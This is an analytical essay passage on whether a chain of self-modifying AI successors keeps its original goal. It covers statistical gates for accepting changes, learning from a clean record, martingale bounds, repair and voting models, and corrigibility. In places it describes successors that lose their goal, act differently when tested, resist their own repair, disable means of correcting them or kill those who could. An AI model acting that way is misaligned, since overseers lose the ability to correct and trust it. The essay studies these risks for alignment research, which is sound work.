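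Strict rules reject many good changes. Cai and colleagues had a model propose 288 changes to a harness for data-science programming. On held-out tasks, between 26 and 38.5 per cent of the changes met the improvement target, depending on how the model had produced them, but only two changes passed validation. The validation rule rejected one change with an estimated gain of 14.6 points, against a target of 5, because the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8. Further runs supported a real improvement.

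Experiments by Wu and colleagues show when an error budget is worth using. In one, a program adjusted its own settings for computing integrals, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight sample problems, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one harmful change. With an error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5 per cent test on each change did just as well with fewer comparisons. In a second set of simulations, the budget further reduced useless changes but lowered the agents' scores, because they missed more real improvements. If a change is worth 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the agent can make 512 observations, the plain 5 per cent test detects it 29 per cent of the time. When the allowed error shrinks with each attempt,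 the test at the tenth attempt detects it 4.6 per cent of the time, and no test with the same allowed error could detect it more than 14.6 per cent of the time.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared their method with two versions of Wu and colleagues' whole-run test. One version never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a tolerated amount. Their agents answered questions and wrote code over 30 rounds in each run. When the agents followed the score, 45.6 per cent of accepted changes brought no improvement, compared with 2.8 per cent under Gao and colleagues' method, which also produced the highest average gain.

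A limit on the share of accepted changes that are bad allows more bad changes as more changes are accepted. If 1 per cent are bad, a thousand accepted changes include ten bad ones on average. That may be acceptable when a bad change loses a few points, but it is no protection when one bad change can end the chain. The settings in the main experiment were also loose, since the guarantee allowed up to 30 per cent of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more.

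### When the evidence per change has a limit

Summable errors can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues proved that if each attempt uses at most a fixed number of yes-or-no observations and the shares of the error budget are summable, an endless run accepts only finitely many changes. The shares keep shrinking but the evidence per attempt is capped, so eventually almost nothing can pass. Their bound on the number of accepted changes is far too large to predict when this would happen in practice.

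*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* quantifies a similar limit for a gate that judges proposed changes by a fixed set of measurements. Safe and unsafe changes overlap on these measurements, so a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. If the errors fall as 1/n^p with *p* above 1, the expected total number of safe changes accepted is finite. If the errors shrink as slowly as 1/(n ln² n), their sum is still finite, but the best possible gate may keep accepting safe changes indefinitely.

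The paper also gives an exact upper limit on how many safe changes a gate can accept over any finite number of steps. In its main example, the measurements of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the total error budget is 1. The best gate splits this budget equally across the steps and accepts at most 87 of a million safe changes. With a budget of 0.01 and a billion steps, the limit is about six.

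These figures assume that the gate can't gather more evidence on difficult cases. If the agent can take more measurements of the same change, the two curves move apart and the ceiling rises. A little extra evidence is sometimes enough, as with the 13,400 comparisons for the billionth test. For a long chain, the ceiling therefore matters most for risks that remain hard to assess even with more measurements, such as rare disasters.

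The paper's solution is to verify each change instead of classifying it. Its simplest verifier starts from settings known to be safe, calculates how far the system can move before it could use up its safety margin, and accepts any change within that distance. On GPT-2, a small language model, the method covered 147,456 adjustable numbers and accepted about 35 per cent of changes, with no false acceptances in the tests. The guarantee for GPT-2 depends on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes.

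The paper compares the gate's 87 accepted changes with the 500,000 that a verifier accepting half of a million proposals would allow. But this comparison doesn't measure how much the changes improve the system. A system could accept endless small changes around its starting point without ever becoming much better.

All these methods also need a part that successors can't freely change. Wu and colleagues put the test program, the confirmation data and the record of error budget used in a protected layer that proposed changes can't rewrite, and they say any change to this layer needs a separate argument. An agent that rewrites itself a billion times would probably want to improve its tests too. If each new version of the tests could introduce a mistake, the probabilities of those mistakes must also have a finite sum, and the old tests don't automatically guarantee that.

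Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, faces a related difficulty. His design builds on the tests of Wu and colleagues, keeps the language model frozen and records every decision against a fixed budget. The theorems he uses assume that the data, tests and components used to judge an agent come from outside it, but a self-modifying agent produces these itself. He treats it as an open conjecture that the theorems still hold in such a loop. He notes that breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but does not show that the conclusion is false. In his live coding runs, he left out the part that gates changes to the harness because it took too long.

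### Coding agents that follow the benchmark

The most impressive self-improving agents use no error budget. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that open-ended systems which edit their own code have improved on benchmarks without having to prove anything. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code after comparing its attempts at several tasks, or after comparing its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. Its score on the programming benchmark Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent with the same underlying language model. The improved code scored 96.9 per cent when used with a different model.

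In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between an agent's benchmark score and the success of its descendants. Some high-scoring agents had unproductive descendants, while some lower-scoring agents had more successful ones. The researchers therefore judge an agent by the pooled results of all its descendants so far. This method found better coding agents than earlier methods did, with less computing time.

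These systems can do without a budget partly because they keep an archive of every agent they have made rather than a single chain, so a change that makes an agent worse leaves its parent and the other branches intact. The searches are also short, and failures on the tasks show up within hours. Their success is good evidence that a long series of imperfectly checked changes can increase ability. It is much weaker evidence that such a series preserves a goal, because an agent that does well on programming tasks while being tested but would behave differently later gets the same score as one that wouldn't.

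## Failures that are linked, and learning from survival

Better checking can lower the risk at later steps. An agent's estimate of the risk can also fall while the checking stays the same, because each step that goes well is evidence about the remaining steps. The compounding argument assumes that survival provides no such evidence.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's January 2013 argument objected that failures in successive self-modifications "cannot be logically independent", because all the modifications come from the same design. Either the design has a flaw that spoils modifications with some frequency, or it has no such flaw and never spoils them. An observer who sees steps 3, 4, 5 and 7 go wrong can be certain that the flaw exists, while the flaw becomes less likely if the first ten steps go well.

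How much a run of good steps lowers the probability of a flaw depends on how often the flaw would cause a failure. If an observer starts at even odds that a flaw exists and sees ten good steps, the probability falls to 0.1 per cent for a flaw that causes failure half the time, but only to 49.7 per cent for one that does so once in a thousand steps. The commenter acknowledged that a clean record is weak evidence against rare flaws.

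### Sound or flawed

Suppose AI number 1 gives even odds to two possibilities: its design is sound and no step will ever fail, or it has a flaw that ruins one step in a thousand. Its trust in the first step is 1 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.9995, and its trust in the chain is

survival probability after *n* steps = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999^n

The flawed half shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, and trust levels off at 0.5. The table compares this agent with two others that have the same trust in their immediate successor.

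| What AI number 1 believes | 1 step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | A billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 1 in 2,000 risk | 99.95% | 60.6% | 0.7% | 10^(−217,000) |
| 50% sound, 50% fails 1 step in 1,000 | 99.95% | 68.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% sound, 1% fails 1 step in 20 | 99.95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Trust in one step is therefore a poor guide to trust in a long chain. If trust in the first step is 0.9995, long-run trust can be anything from 0 to 0.9995, and it equals the probability that the design has no flaw. How often a flaw would cause failures affects only how soon trust reaches that level.

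The agent with even odds also meets the summability test without any better checking, because its conditional failure rates add up to about 0.69 over an endless chain. After 1,000 good steps, the probability that its design is flawed has dropped from 50 to 27 per cent, so the risk at the next step is 0.00027, down from 0.0005. After 10,000 good steps, the risk is about one in 22 million.

No chain becomes safer in the process. Of a million chains like this one, about half a million have the flaw, and nearly all of those lose the goal within 10,000 steps. The other half million were sound from the start. A 50 per cent chance of losing the goal is still very bad. AI number 1 can reduce it only by finding out more about its design before it starts the chain, much as an agent that reasons by proof has to settle its doubts about its axioms.

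The commenter thought Yudkowsky knew all this and had in mind a designer reckless enough to build in such a flaw. That reading makes sense of the original argument, because if someone already knows that a design fails once in a thousand steps, a run of good steps is luck and gives them no reason to revise that rate. The formula with a constant ε describes an agent that is certain of its own failure rate, which few agents would be.

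### An unknown failure rate

Suppose an agent has no idea how often its steps fail and considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its trust that the chain survives *n* steps is then 1/(n + 1).

To see why, imagine drawing a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, with the step failing if the number is below the failure rate. The chain survives *n* steps if the failure rate is smaller than all *n* draws. As far as the agent knows, the rate is also a random number between 0 and 1, so each of the *n* + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the smallest.

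After *m* successes, the chance of surviving *n* more steps is 1/(m + n + 1) divided by 1/(m + 1), which comes to

(m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

A chain that has survived a thousand steps has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving another thousand and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. As a rule of thumb, a chain of any age has about an even chance of lasting that long again.

Here the conditional failure rate at step *k* is 1/(k + 1). This rate shrinks, but its sum over all steps is infinite, so trust still goes to zero, though far more slowly than in the compounding argument. The chance of surviving a billion steps is about one in a billion. With a constant failure rate of one half, which gives the same trust in the first step, the chance is about 10^(−301,000,000).

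Trust goes to zero because the agent gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. If it gives that rate even a 1 per cent chance and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over all other rates, its trust levels off at 1 per cent. A good record then quickly raises the probability of a zero failure rate, from 1 per cent to 99 per cent after 10,000 successes.

Engineers take seriously the possibility that simple software, which doesn't wear out, has a failure rate of zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call a program perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, and they update the probability of perfection as they see more operation without failure. For aircraft software, the chance of no failure over the whole lifetime of every aircraft of one type is at least the probability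 of perfection. Certifiers still want some assurance in case the software does have a fault, and flight tests without a failure can provide it.

However, a record of *m* good steps is strong evidence only against flaws that strike much more often than once in *m* steps. An agent at even odds about a flaw that strikes once in a billion steps will still be at almost exactly even odds after 10,000 successes, yet over 10 billion steps such a flaw nearly always ruins the chain. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) acknowledged that it isn't possible to confirm numerically that software meets a very high dependability requirement, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The difficulty is worse for the first agent in a chain, because the record that would justify trusting a billion steps takes about a billion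 steps to collect.

### When a clean record proves little

All of this assumes that failures show up in the record. Suppose the agent again has even odds of being flawed, but when a step loses the goal, there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever notices. After 10,000 steps, a flawed chain has almost certainly lost the goal, but in one case in ten its record is still clean. A chain with a clean record therefore has a probability of 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent, of having already lost the goal. With perfect detection, the probability of a flaw would be 0.005 per cent. A longer record doesn't help, because the 9 per cent comes from failures that nobody will ever notice.

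Ten per cent may be optimistic, since the agents that keep the record may themselves have gone wrong. A participant in the January discussion gave the example of a bug that causes an AI to mislabel bugs. If observers notice only one loss in a hundred, a clean record of any length lowers the probability of a flaw from 50 per cent to 49.7.

Gao and colleagues measured a mild case in their experiments. The agents that followed the score recorded every accepted change as a success, though nearly half brought no improvement. Their largest fall from an earlier peak averaged about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 under the stricter method. Part of the problem was that the agents reused the same validation questions from round to round, so a change could look good by suiting those questions. The stricter test raises its threshold for accepting a change in proportion to the chance that the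 next question has come up before. How far to raise it is an assumption, because the guarantee holds only if the designers have set a true upper limit on how much reuse can make a bad change look better.

A clean record also counts for less when successors differ a great deal from their ancestors. The formulas treat every step as a draw from one process, like repeated rolls of one die. But suppose a flaw has no effect until a successor is clever enough to find a loophole in its goal, which first happens at step 100,000. The first 99,999 steps go well whether or not the flaw exists, so they are no evidence about it. Fallenstein raises this kind of concern about descendants that have spread beyond the solar system.

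Wu and colleagues distinguish testing a trained model from testing the procedure that produced it. Testing a model on new examples can support the claim that it is better than the old one, but showing that the training procedure will produce good models in future takes fresh runs of the whole procedure. A chain of a thousand good successors includes a thousand runs of the procedure that chooses successors only if that procedure stayed the same. Each time an agent rewrites the procedure, it loses some of this evidence. It can still learn from survival about whatever the generations share, such as their hardware or an unaltered proof checker.

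### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt proposed another way of linking failures, using a martingale. The standard example of a martingale is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the gambler has, on average, as much after the next bet as before it.

Asked what quantity would play the part of the money, Fallenstein offered an interpretation. Imagine the leader of an intergalactic civilisation that wants to survive forever. Let X be the fraction of the universe's resources that it controls, from 0 to 1. If X ever reaches 0, the civilisation is finished and X stays at 0. Now suppose the leader finds a strategy under which X never falls in expectation, meaning that its average future value, given everything known now, is at least its present value. Then:

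1. X is never more than 1, so its average value at any later time is at most the probability that it is above 0 at that time.
2. The strategy keeps that average at or above the present value of X.
3. The probability that X is above 0 at the later time is therefore at least the present value of X.
4. Since X can't recover from 0, being above 0 at a late time means never having hit 0 before it. This is true for every later time, however distant, so the probability of never hitting 0 is at least the present value of X.

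A civilisation that starts with 99 per cent of the resources has at least a 99 per cent chance of lasting forever. To apply this to AI, Fallenstein replaced the share of resources with some measure of an AI's quality that reaches 0 exactly when a catastrophe happens.

Steinhardt pointed out that her process is technically a *submartingale*, whose expected value can rise over time but not fall. He had been thinking of the mirror image, where 1 means failure and 0 means success. Suppose a measure of danger starts at 0.01, and each step is equally likely to multiply it by 1.5 or 0.5. Its average never changes, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent, even if the chain never ends. Every step makes a substantial random change, as Steinhardt had promised, but the typical danger shrinks to less than a millionth of its starting value within 100 steps.

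This arrangement can't last if every step carries the same risk of sudden catastrophe. Suppose an AI's quality starts at 0.5 and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of sending it straight to 0. To keep the average constant, the quality has to rise by about a millionth of its value at every successful step. After about 693,000 steps it reaches 1 and can't rise further, so gains can no longer offset the risk. A designer who wants the guarantee to last has to reduce the risk over time.

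Fallenstein complained that the proposal mostly restated the goal, a positive probability of never failing. The condition was slightly more specific, but it didn't explain how to achieve that goal. The complaint is correct in an exact sense, because the survival probability is itself a quality measure of this kind. Let S be the probability, given everything that has happened so far, that the chain never fails. S is between 0 and 1, drops to 0 when the chain fails, and stays there if failure is permanent. By the rules of probability, the average of S after the next step equals S now. So if a chain has a 90 per cent chance of never failing, a suitable measure that starts at 0.9 exists, and by Fallenstein's bound the reverse is also true.

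For the agent at even odds about its design, S starts at 0.5. The first step succeeds with probability 0.9995, raising S to 0.50025, and fails with probability 0.0005, dropping S to 0. The average is still 0.5, so S is already a martingale when the agent learns from survival. After 1,000 successful steps S is 0.73, and after 10,000 it is 0.99995. For an endless chain with a known constant risk, S is 0 from the start.

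Steinhardt answered that a restatement can be important when it suggests approaches. He imagined an agent that accepts a risk only if it expects to learn something that will lower its later risks by at least as much. For example, an agent that sees a 50 per cent chance of a disastrous flaw in its design might accept a test with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, if the test would reliably reveal a flaw and the agent would stop if it found one. Its total risk would fall from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

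I think Steinhardt has a point. His condition applies to one step at a time, so an agent could check it without reasoning about its millionth successor. This satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agent can't use S for this, because calculating S requires knowing how the whole chain will go. It needs a measure it can evaluate now, and neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein proposed one.

Yudkowsky objected that he couldn't see where the statistical guarantees inside the martingale would come from. He argued that statistical testing couldn't provide them unless the cases were independent draws from the same distribution, because "otherwise every context shift breaks the guarantee". The reply was that not all statistical tests need that assumption.

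Both sides were partly right. Wu and colleagues test changes with a betting game, which is a martingale argument and doesn't require independence. If the new version is no improvement, the imaginary stake can't grow on average, whatever has happened before, and this limits its chance of ever reaching the level needed for approval. This is Steinhardt's bound with the stake in place of the danger, and mathematicians call it Ville's inequality. But the condition that the stake can't grow on average applies to a declared set of test conditions. Wu and colleagues say the premises need rechecking if the conditions or the scoring change, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about context shifts.

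Sengupta deals with shifts that the agent itself causes. He cites a 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining can still settle down if each change to the system shifts the data by a small enough amount. To keep the changes small enough to measure, his design lets the agent adjust only the software around a frozen language model and the agent's own preferences among a fixed list of strategy instructions. This means the agent can only select among things the frozen model can already do. Requiring successors to resemble their ancestors makes the guarantees more believable but limits how much the agent can improve.

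### The multiple stage fallacy

In March 2016 Yudkowsky warned against the *multiple stage fallacy*, in which someone breaks an event into stages, gives each stage a probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each one a 50 per cent chance, for a total of about 2 per cent. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74 per cent.

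Yudkowsky's main criticism was that each probability must be estimated assuming that all the earlier stages went well. If Trump has won the first four stages, then most people were wrong about his appeal, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. He thought that even people who know this rule don't change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

The formula for an unknown failure rate gives an idea of how much they should. Someone who considered every failure rate equally likely would have agreed with Silver that Trump had a 50 per cent chance at the first stage. But they would have given him a 1/7 chance, or 14 per cent, of passing all six, and after he had passed four, a 5/7 chance, or 71 per cent, of passing the remaining two. This is so close to the market's figure partly by luck, since the traders knew a lot about the race besides the number of stages passed.

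Yudkowsky listed two other errors. People overlook that an outcome may be reachable in several ways. For example, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage to make the sixth, a convention fight, unnecessary. People also avoid assigning probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they can make anything look impossible by listing enough stages.

It is debatable whether this is a fallacy or just a set of avoidable mistakes, because the chain rule requires multiplying conditional probabilities. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics will work was Yudkowsky's most extreme example, replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

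Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues that calling an estimate conditional doesn't make it so. He imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. Asked about 2093, given survival until then, the person might think 99 per cent sounds reasonable. The same answer for every year of a century gives a 63 per cent chance of extinction. But a world that has lived with superintelligence for decades has probably got something right, so its yearly risk should be lower. If the 1 per cent risk in the first year came from even odds between no danger and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the chance of extinction over the century would be 43 per cent, and it would never exceed 50 per cent over any longer period.

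The compounding argument multiplies probabilities across a billion stages, so the warning applies to it too. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that "from beginning to end, I've never used this style of reasoning". The 2013 argument is at least careful on the main point, since it covers only risks that remain after conditioning on earlier success. But applying it to a particular design still requires a number for ε, and a designer's estimate of one in a million per change is probably a judgement about the first change, not about the millionth after 999,999 successes.

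Accounting for uncertainty about the failure rate greatly raises the estimated chance of survival, but the chain may still be very likely to fail. If the failure rate is a constant one in a million per step, the chance of surviving a billion steps is e^(−1000). If one in a million is instead the designer's average over a smooth range of possible rates, the chance can be about 0.1 per cent.

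## Failures that can be repaired

The estimates so far count a chain as lost at its first failure. In ordinary software, though, programmers may introduce a bug in the fourth version and remove it in the sixth, so it never affects people who use the tenth. If something can restore an agent's goal in the same way, the estimated survival probability is too low, because it leaves out every chain that failed and recovered.

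### A chain that breaks and mends

Suppose each generation is either on goal or off goal. An on-goal agent produces an off-goal successor with probability ε, the break rate. An off-goal agent produces an on-goal successor with probability *r*, the repair rate. The repair may come from the agent's own debugging, another agent or people.

Let t_n be the probability that generation *n* is on goal. The next generation can be on goal in two ways: its parent was on goal and the step did not break anything, or its parent was off goal and the step repaired the damage. So

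t_(n+1) = t_n × (1 − ε) + (1 − t_n) × r

Trust stops changing when the expected loss, t × ε, equals the expected gain, (1 − t) × r. That happens at

t = r/(r + ε)

If ε is 0.01 and *r* is 0.1, trust settles at 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. The distance from that level is multiplied by 1 − ε − *r* = 0.89 at each step, so trust in a chain that starts certainly on goal is 94 per cent after 10 steps and 91 per cent after 40. Without repair, it would be 67 per cent after 40 steps and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

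As long as steps can break the goal, trust goes to zero only if the repair rate *r* is zero. A small *r* may still leave very little trust, because the level depends on the ratio of the repair rate to the break rate. Trust settles at 50 per cent when the two rates are equal, and at 99 per cent when the repair rate is 99 times the break rate.

After a thousand steps, this chain has almost certainly lost its goal at least once, but the thousandth generation still has a 91 per cent chance of being on goal. On-goal runs last 100 generations on average, and the off-goal runs between them last 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the off-goal agents do. If they only waste electricity, the chain loses about a tenth of its work.

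### Failures that nothing can undo

An *irrecoverable failure* is one that no later successor or outside party can undo. For example, a successor might kill everyone who could have corrected it, or disable every means of changing its code. Let δ be the probability that a step ends in such a failure, and suppose for now that δ is the same for on-goal and off-goal agents. The probability that the chain gets through *n* steps without an irrecoverable failure is (1 − δ)^n, so trust is t_n × (1 − δ)^n. The table uses the same ε and *r* as before.

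| Steps | No repair | Repair | Repair, but 1 step in a million is irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−44) | 91% | 90% |
| 1 million | 10^(−4,365) | 91% | 33% |
| 1 billion | 10^(−4,365,000) | 91% | 10^(−434) |

The compounding argument now applies only to δ. To have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding irrecoverable failure for a billion steps, a chain needs a δ of about 10^(−11), the figure that applied to ε when every failure was permanent. Recoverable failures can be much more common, as long as repairs are even more common.

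The assumption that δ is the same in both states is optimistic, since an off-goal agent may have a motive to prevent its own repair. If on-goal agents never cause an irrecoverable failure and off-goal agents cause one in every thousand generations, then with the same ε and *r* the chain has a half-life of about 7,700 generations. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 lengthens the half-life to about 35,000 generations, because the chain spends less time off-goal. Fast repair is therefore useful even when trust would settle at a high level without it.

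### Hume, Lewis and Reichenbach

Philosophers have argued about the same calculation since the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume described a person who does a sum and, knowing that people make mistakes, believes the answer only with some probability. The person may also be wrong about that probability, and wrong again about how reliable their estimate of it is. Hume thought each new doubt must weaken the belief, until "at last there remain nothing of the original probability". Since people plainly do go on believing things, he inferred that belief doesn't rest on reason alone, not that nobody should believe anything.

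Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, trace the trouble to a missing term. Let A be the statement that the sum is right and B the statement that the person's reckoning is reliable. Many readers of Hume have taken the probability of A to be P(A|B) × P(B), where P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. Repeating this for each further doubt gives a longer and longer product of numbers below 1. But the answer may be right even if the reckoning is unreliable, for instance because two slips cancel out. The correct formula is

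P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

In their example, each statement has a probability of 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.5 if the next one is false. The person's confidence in A is 0.9 after one doubt, 0.86 after two and 0.844 after three, and it converges to 5/6. This is the repair formula with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made Hume's mistake in 1929. He held that a statement can be probable only if something else is certain, because a chain of merely probable reasons would reduce the probability of its conclusion to zero. Hans Reichenbach disagreed, and the two men argued about it for more than twenty years. Bertrand Russell published the same faulty multiplication in 1948 but conceded the point when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis did not concede, and at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 1951 he doubted that the extra term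 would help and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a chain could settle at any value other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without replying.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) prove this in *Fading Foundations*. If each statement has probability α when the one behind it is true and β when it is false, the conclusion of an endless chain has probability β/(1 − α + β). With α = 1 − ε and β = r, this is r/(r + ε). In their example, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she did not. A bacterium named Barbara, with an endless line of ancestors, then has the trait with probability 2/3.

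The level at which trust settles rises with both α and β, so when these rates are uncertain, a range for each gives a range for that level. If ε lies between 0.005 and 0.02 and *r* between 0.05 and 0.2, trust settles between 71 and 98 per cent.

The title of their book refers to the dwindling influence of the chain's starting point. Whether Barbara's ancestor 100 generations back had the trait changes the probability that she has it by only 0.97^100, or about 5 percentage points. An ancestor 1,000 generations back makes practically no difference.

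This is good news for justified beliefs, because nobody needs to find a certain foundation, but it is a problem for a chain of agents that should preserve the first agent's goal. Suppose two designers start chains that are identical except that one begins with goal G and the other with goal H. If breaks and repairs depend only on the current agent, and the influence of the first agent fades, both chains end up with the same probability of pursuing G, and likewise for H. The probabilities of G and H can't both be 91 per cent, so a repair rate that works for both designers requires a record of the original goal that outlasts the agent's failures, such as a stored copy or people who remember what they wanted.

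Hume's example also makes repair look easier than it is. A careless person can get a sum right by luck, and will answer a yes-or-no question correctly about half the time. But an agent that has lost its goal could have any of a vast number of others, so it has almost no chance of returning to the original one by accident. Nearly all of *r* therefore has to come from correction aimed at the original goal.

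The starting point keeps its influence in what Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the exceptional class, where α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 so quickly that the product of the factors (α − β) stays above zero. In a chain of agents, the break rates and the repair rates must then both have finite sums. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that such a chain is close to one in which each statement logically entails the next, which is the ideal behind approval by proof. The chain preserves the first agent's goal because the goal hardly ever changes.

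### What the corrections aim at

Commenters on Yudkowsky's January 2013 argument disagreed about where repairs come from. One objected that the fourth or tenth generation might solve a problem the designers fail to solve. The commenter wrote that it was wrong to assume a bug would persist through a billion modifications without anyone finding and fixing it. A half-baked agent might "muddle through", repairing itself as it grew smarter and learned more about its purpose.

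A second commenter replied that the argument concerns *self*-modification, and that an agent whose bug makes it mislabel bugs may add new ones instead.

In the repair model, the optimist and the pessimist can both be right, because they are talking about different bugs. Suppose one step in a hundred introduces a flaw, and the agent repairs flaws at a rate of 0.1. If one flaw in 10,000 damages the agent's ability to recognise flaws, and nobody outside the agent can help, irrecoverable flaws arise at a rate of 0.01 × 0.0001, or one per million steps, as in the last column of the table. An irrecoverable flaw is therefore unlikely in the first 10,000 steps, where the optimist is right, but almost certain over a billion, where the pessimist is right.

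*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a slower way for a judge to go wrong. Bugs that don't hurt performance are very hard to detect, so they may accumulate over generations, like mutations, until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down completely. Suppose one such bug slips in every hundred steps on average, and the judge fails once it has 50. The chain is almost certainly fine after 2,500 steps and almost certainly broken after 10,000, and its clean record before the failure gives no warning.

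Finding and removing just 1 per cent of the bugs present in each generation prevents this. The average number then settles at one, and the chance of ever having 50 at once is negligible. But this works only if the agent can eventually find every kind of bug. Yampolskiy also suggests that a system may lose the ability to understand itself as it becomes more complex, in which case it would remove a smaller share of its bugs just as removing them became more important.

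A third commenter asked what the corrections would pull the agent towards. Errors in general competence tend to cause trouble for an agent whatever it wants, so it has a reason to fix them. An error that replaces goal H with goal G causes no such trouble, because an agent that wants G is content to want G. The agent might well learn what its designers intended, but the commenter compared this to learning the mass of the Moon, a fact that doesn't by itself change what the agent is trying to do. It would do so only if the agent tended to return to its intended purpose, and that tendency would itself have to survive every modification.

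The optimist answered that an intelligent agent's efforts are not "random stumbling", and that he had meant only to refute the claim of near-certain doom. He did refute the claim that any small risk per step must add up to doom, since that claim holds only if *r* is zero. But he gave no reason to think that *r* is well above zero for goals. His example was that companies such as Google are growing towards machine intelligence while trying to preserve what they value. A company has shareholders, courts and customers outside it who can object when it strays, so it is better evidence for outside correction than for self-repair.

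### Votes among copies

One way to keep a goal from depending on a single judge is to use several. Suppose an agent that reviews a proposed successor makes the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time. If three copies review it and the majority decides, the decision is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

If each copy of a reviewer is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the copies' errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With 15 copies, the majority is wrong about six times in 10 trillion, which gives a 0.06 per cent chance of a wrong majority over a billion steps. The agents can also repair damage by replacing each outvoted copy with a copy of one in the majority, so that a corrupted reviewer lasts for only one round.

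This assumes that the vote count is reliable. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this problem in 1956, in a paper on building reliable organisms from unreliable components. Suppose the component that takes a majority vote itself fails with probability ε. If each of its three inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

When the error rate per round, ε, is 1 per cent, repeated voting keeps the accumulated error at about 1.03 per cent. Without voting, the same error rate would make the signal almost random within a few hundred rounds. Voting stops working when ε reaches one in six, because each round then adds more error than it removes.

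If a single component produces the final answer, the chance of error is at least ε. Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal, and read the bundle as "on" if nearly all of its wires were on. After each operation, a restoring stage built from equally unreliable components pushes a bundle that is mostly on closer to being all on. For components that fail once in 200 operations, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would still give a wrong result about 2.7 per cent of the time, but a bundle of 20,000 wires only about three times in 10^19.

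Von Neumann's result is encouraging because the machinery that does the repairing can be as faulty as everything else. It resolves the worry about a damaged judge if the damage is scattered at random, but not if every copy shares it. Fifteen copies of the same program, given the same input, make the same decision, so a vote among them catches only hardware faults.

Using different programs helps less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which different people separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

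In a 2016 post on redundancy, *Reliability amplification*, Christiano asked how to turn a process that usually produces a well-meaning agent, but fails with some small probability, into one with similar ability that fails much less often. The question arises because a capable agent may build its successor with the help of many copies of itself. If the work requires 100 decisions and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent. If three copies vote on each decision, that chance falls to 3 per cent.

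Voting is simple for a yes-or-no question, but if three copies each write a program, they will probably write three different ones, all of which may be good, so there will be no majority to follow. The copies can vote on smaller questions, such as whether a line does what its author intended. But a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless, so reliable majorities on the small questions don't guarantee a good answer to the large one.

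### Corrigibility as repair

Votes among copies protect a goal that most of the copies still have. If they have all lost it, correction has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from people. An agent is *corrigible* if it helps people correct it, or at least doesn't get in their way. In the repair model, correcting mistakes is part of the same problem as pursuing a given goal, because an agent's willingness to accept correction helps determine *r*. Soares and Fallenstein listed the two as separate challenges.

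Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that corrigibility can sustain itself. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values will pass on the distortion, and later agents may add others. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly, so it has a reason to remove distortions it has inherited. Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts out corrigible enough will tend to become more so. Designers could then aim for the basin rather than an exact target that they would have to hold forever.

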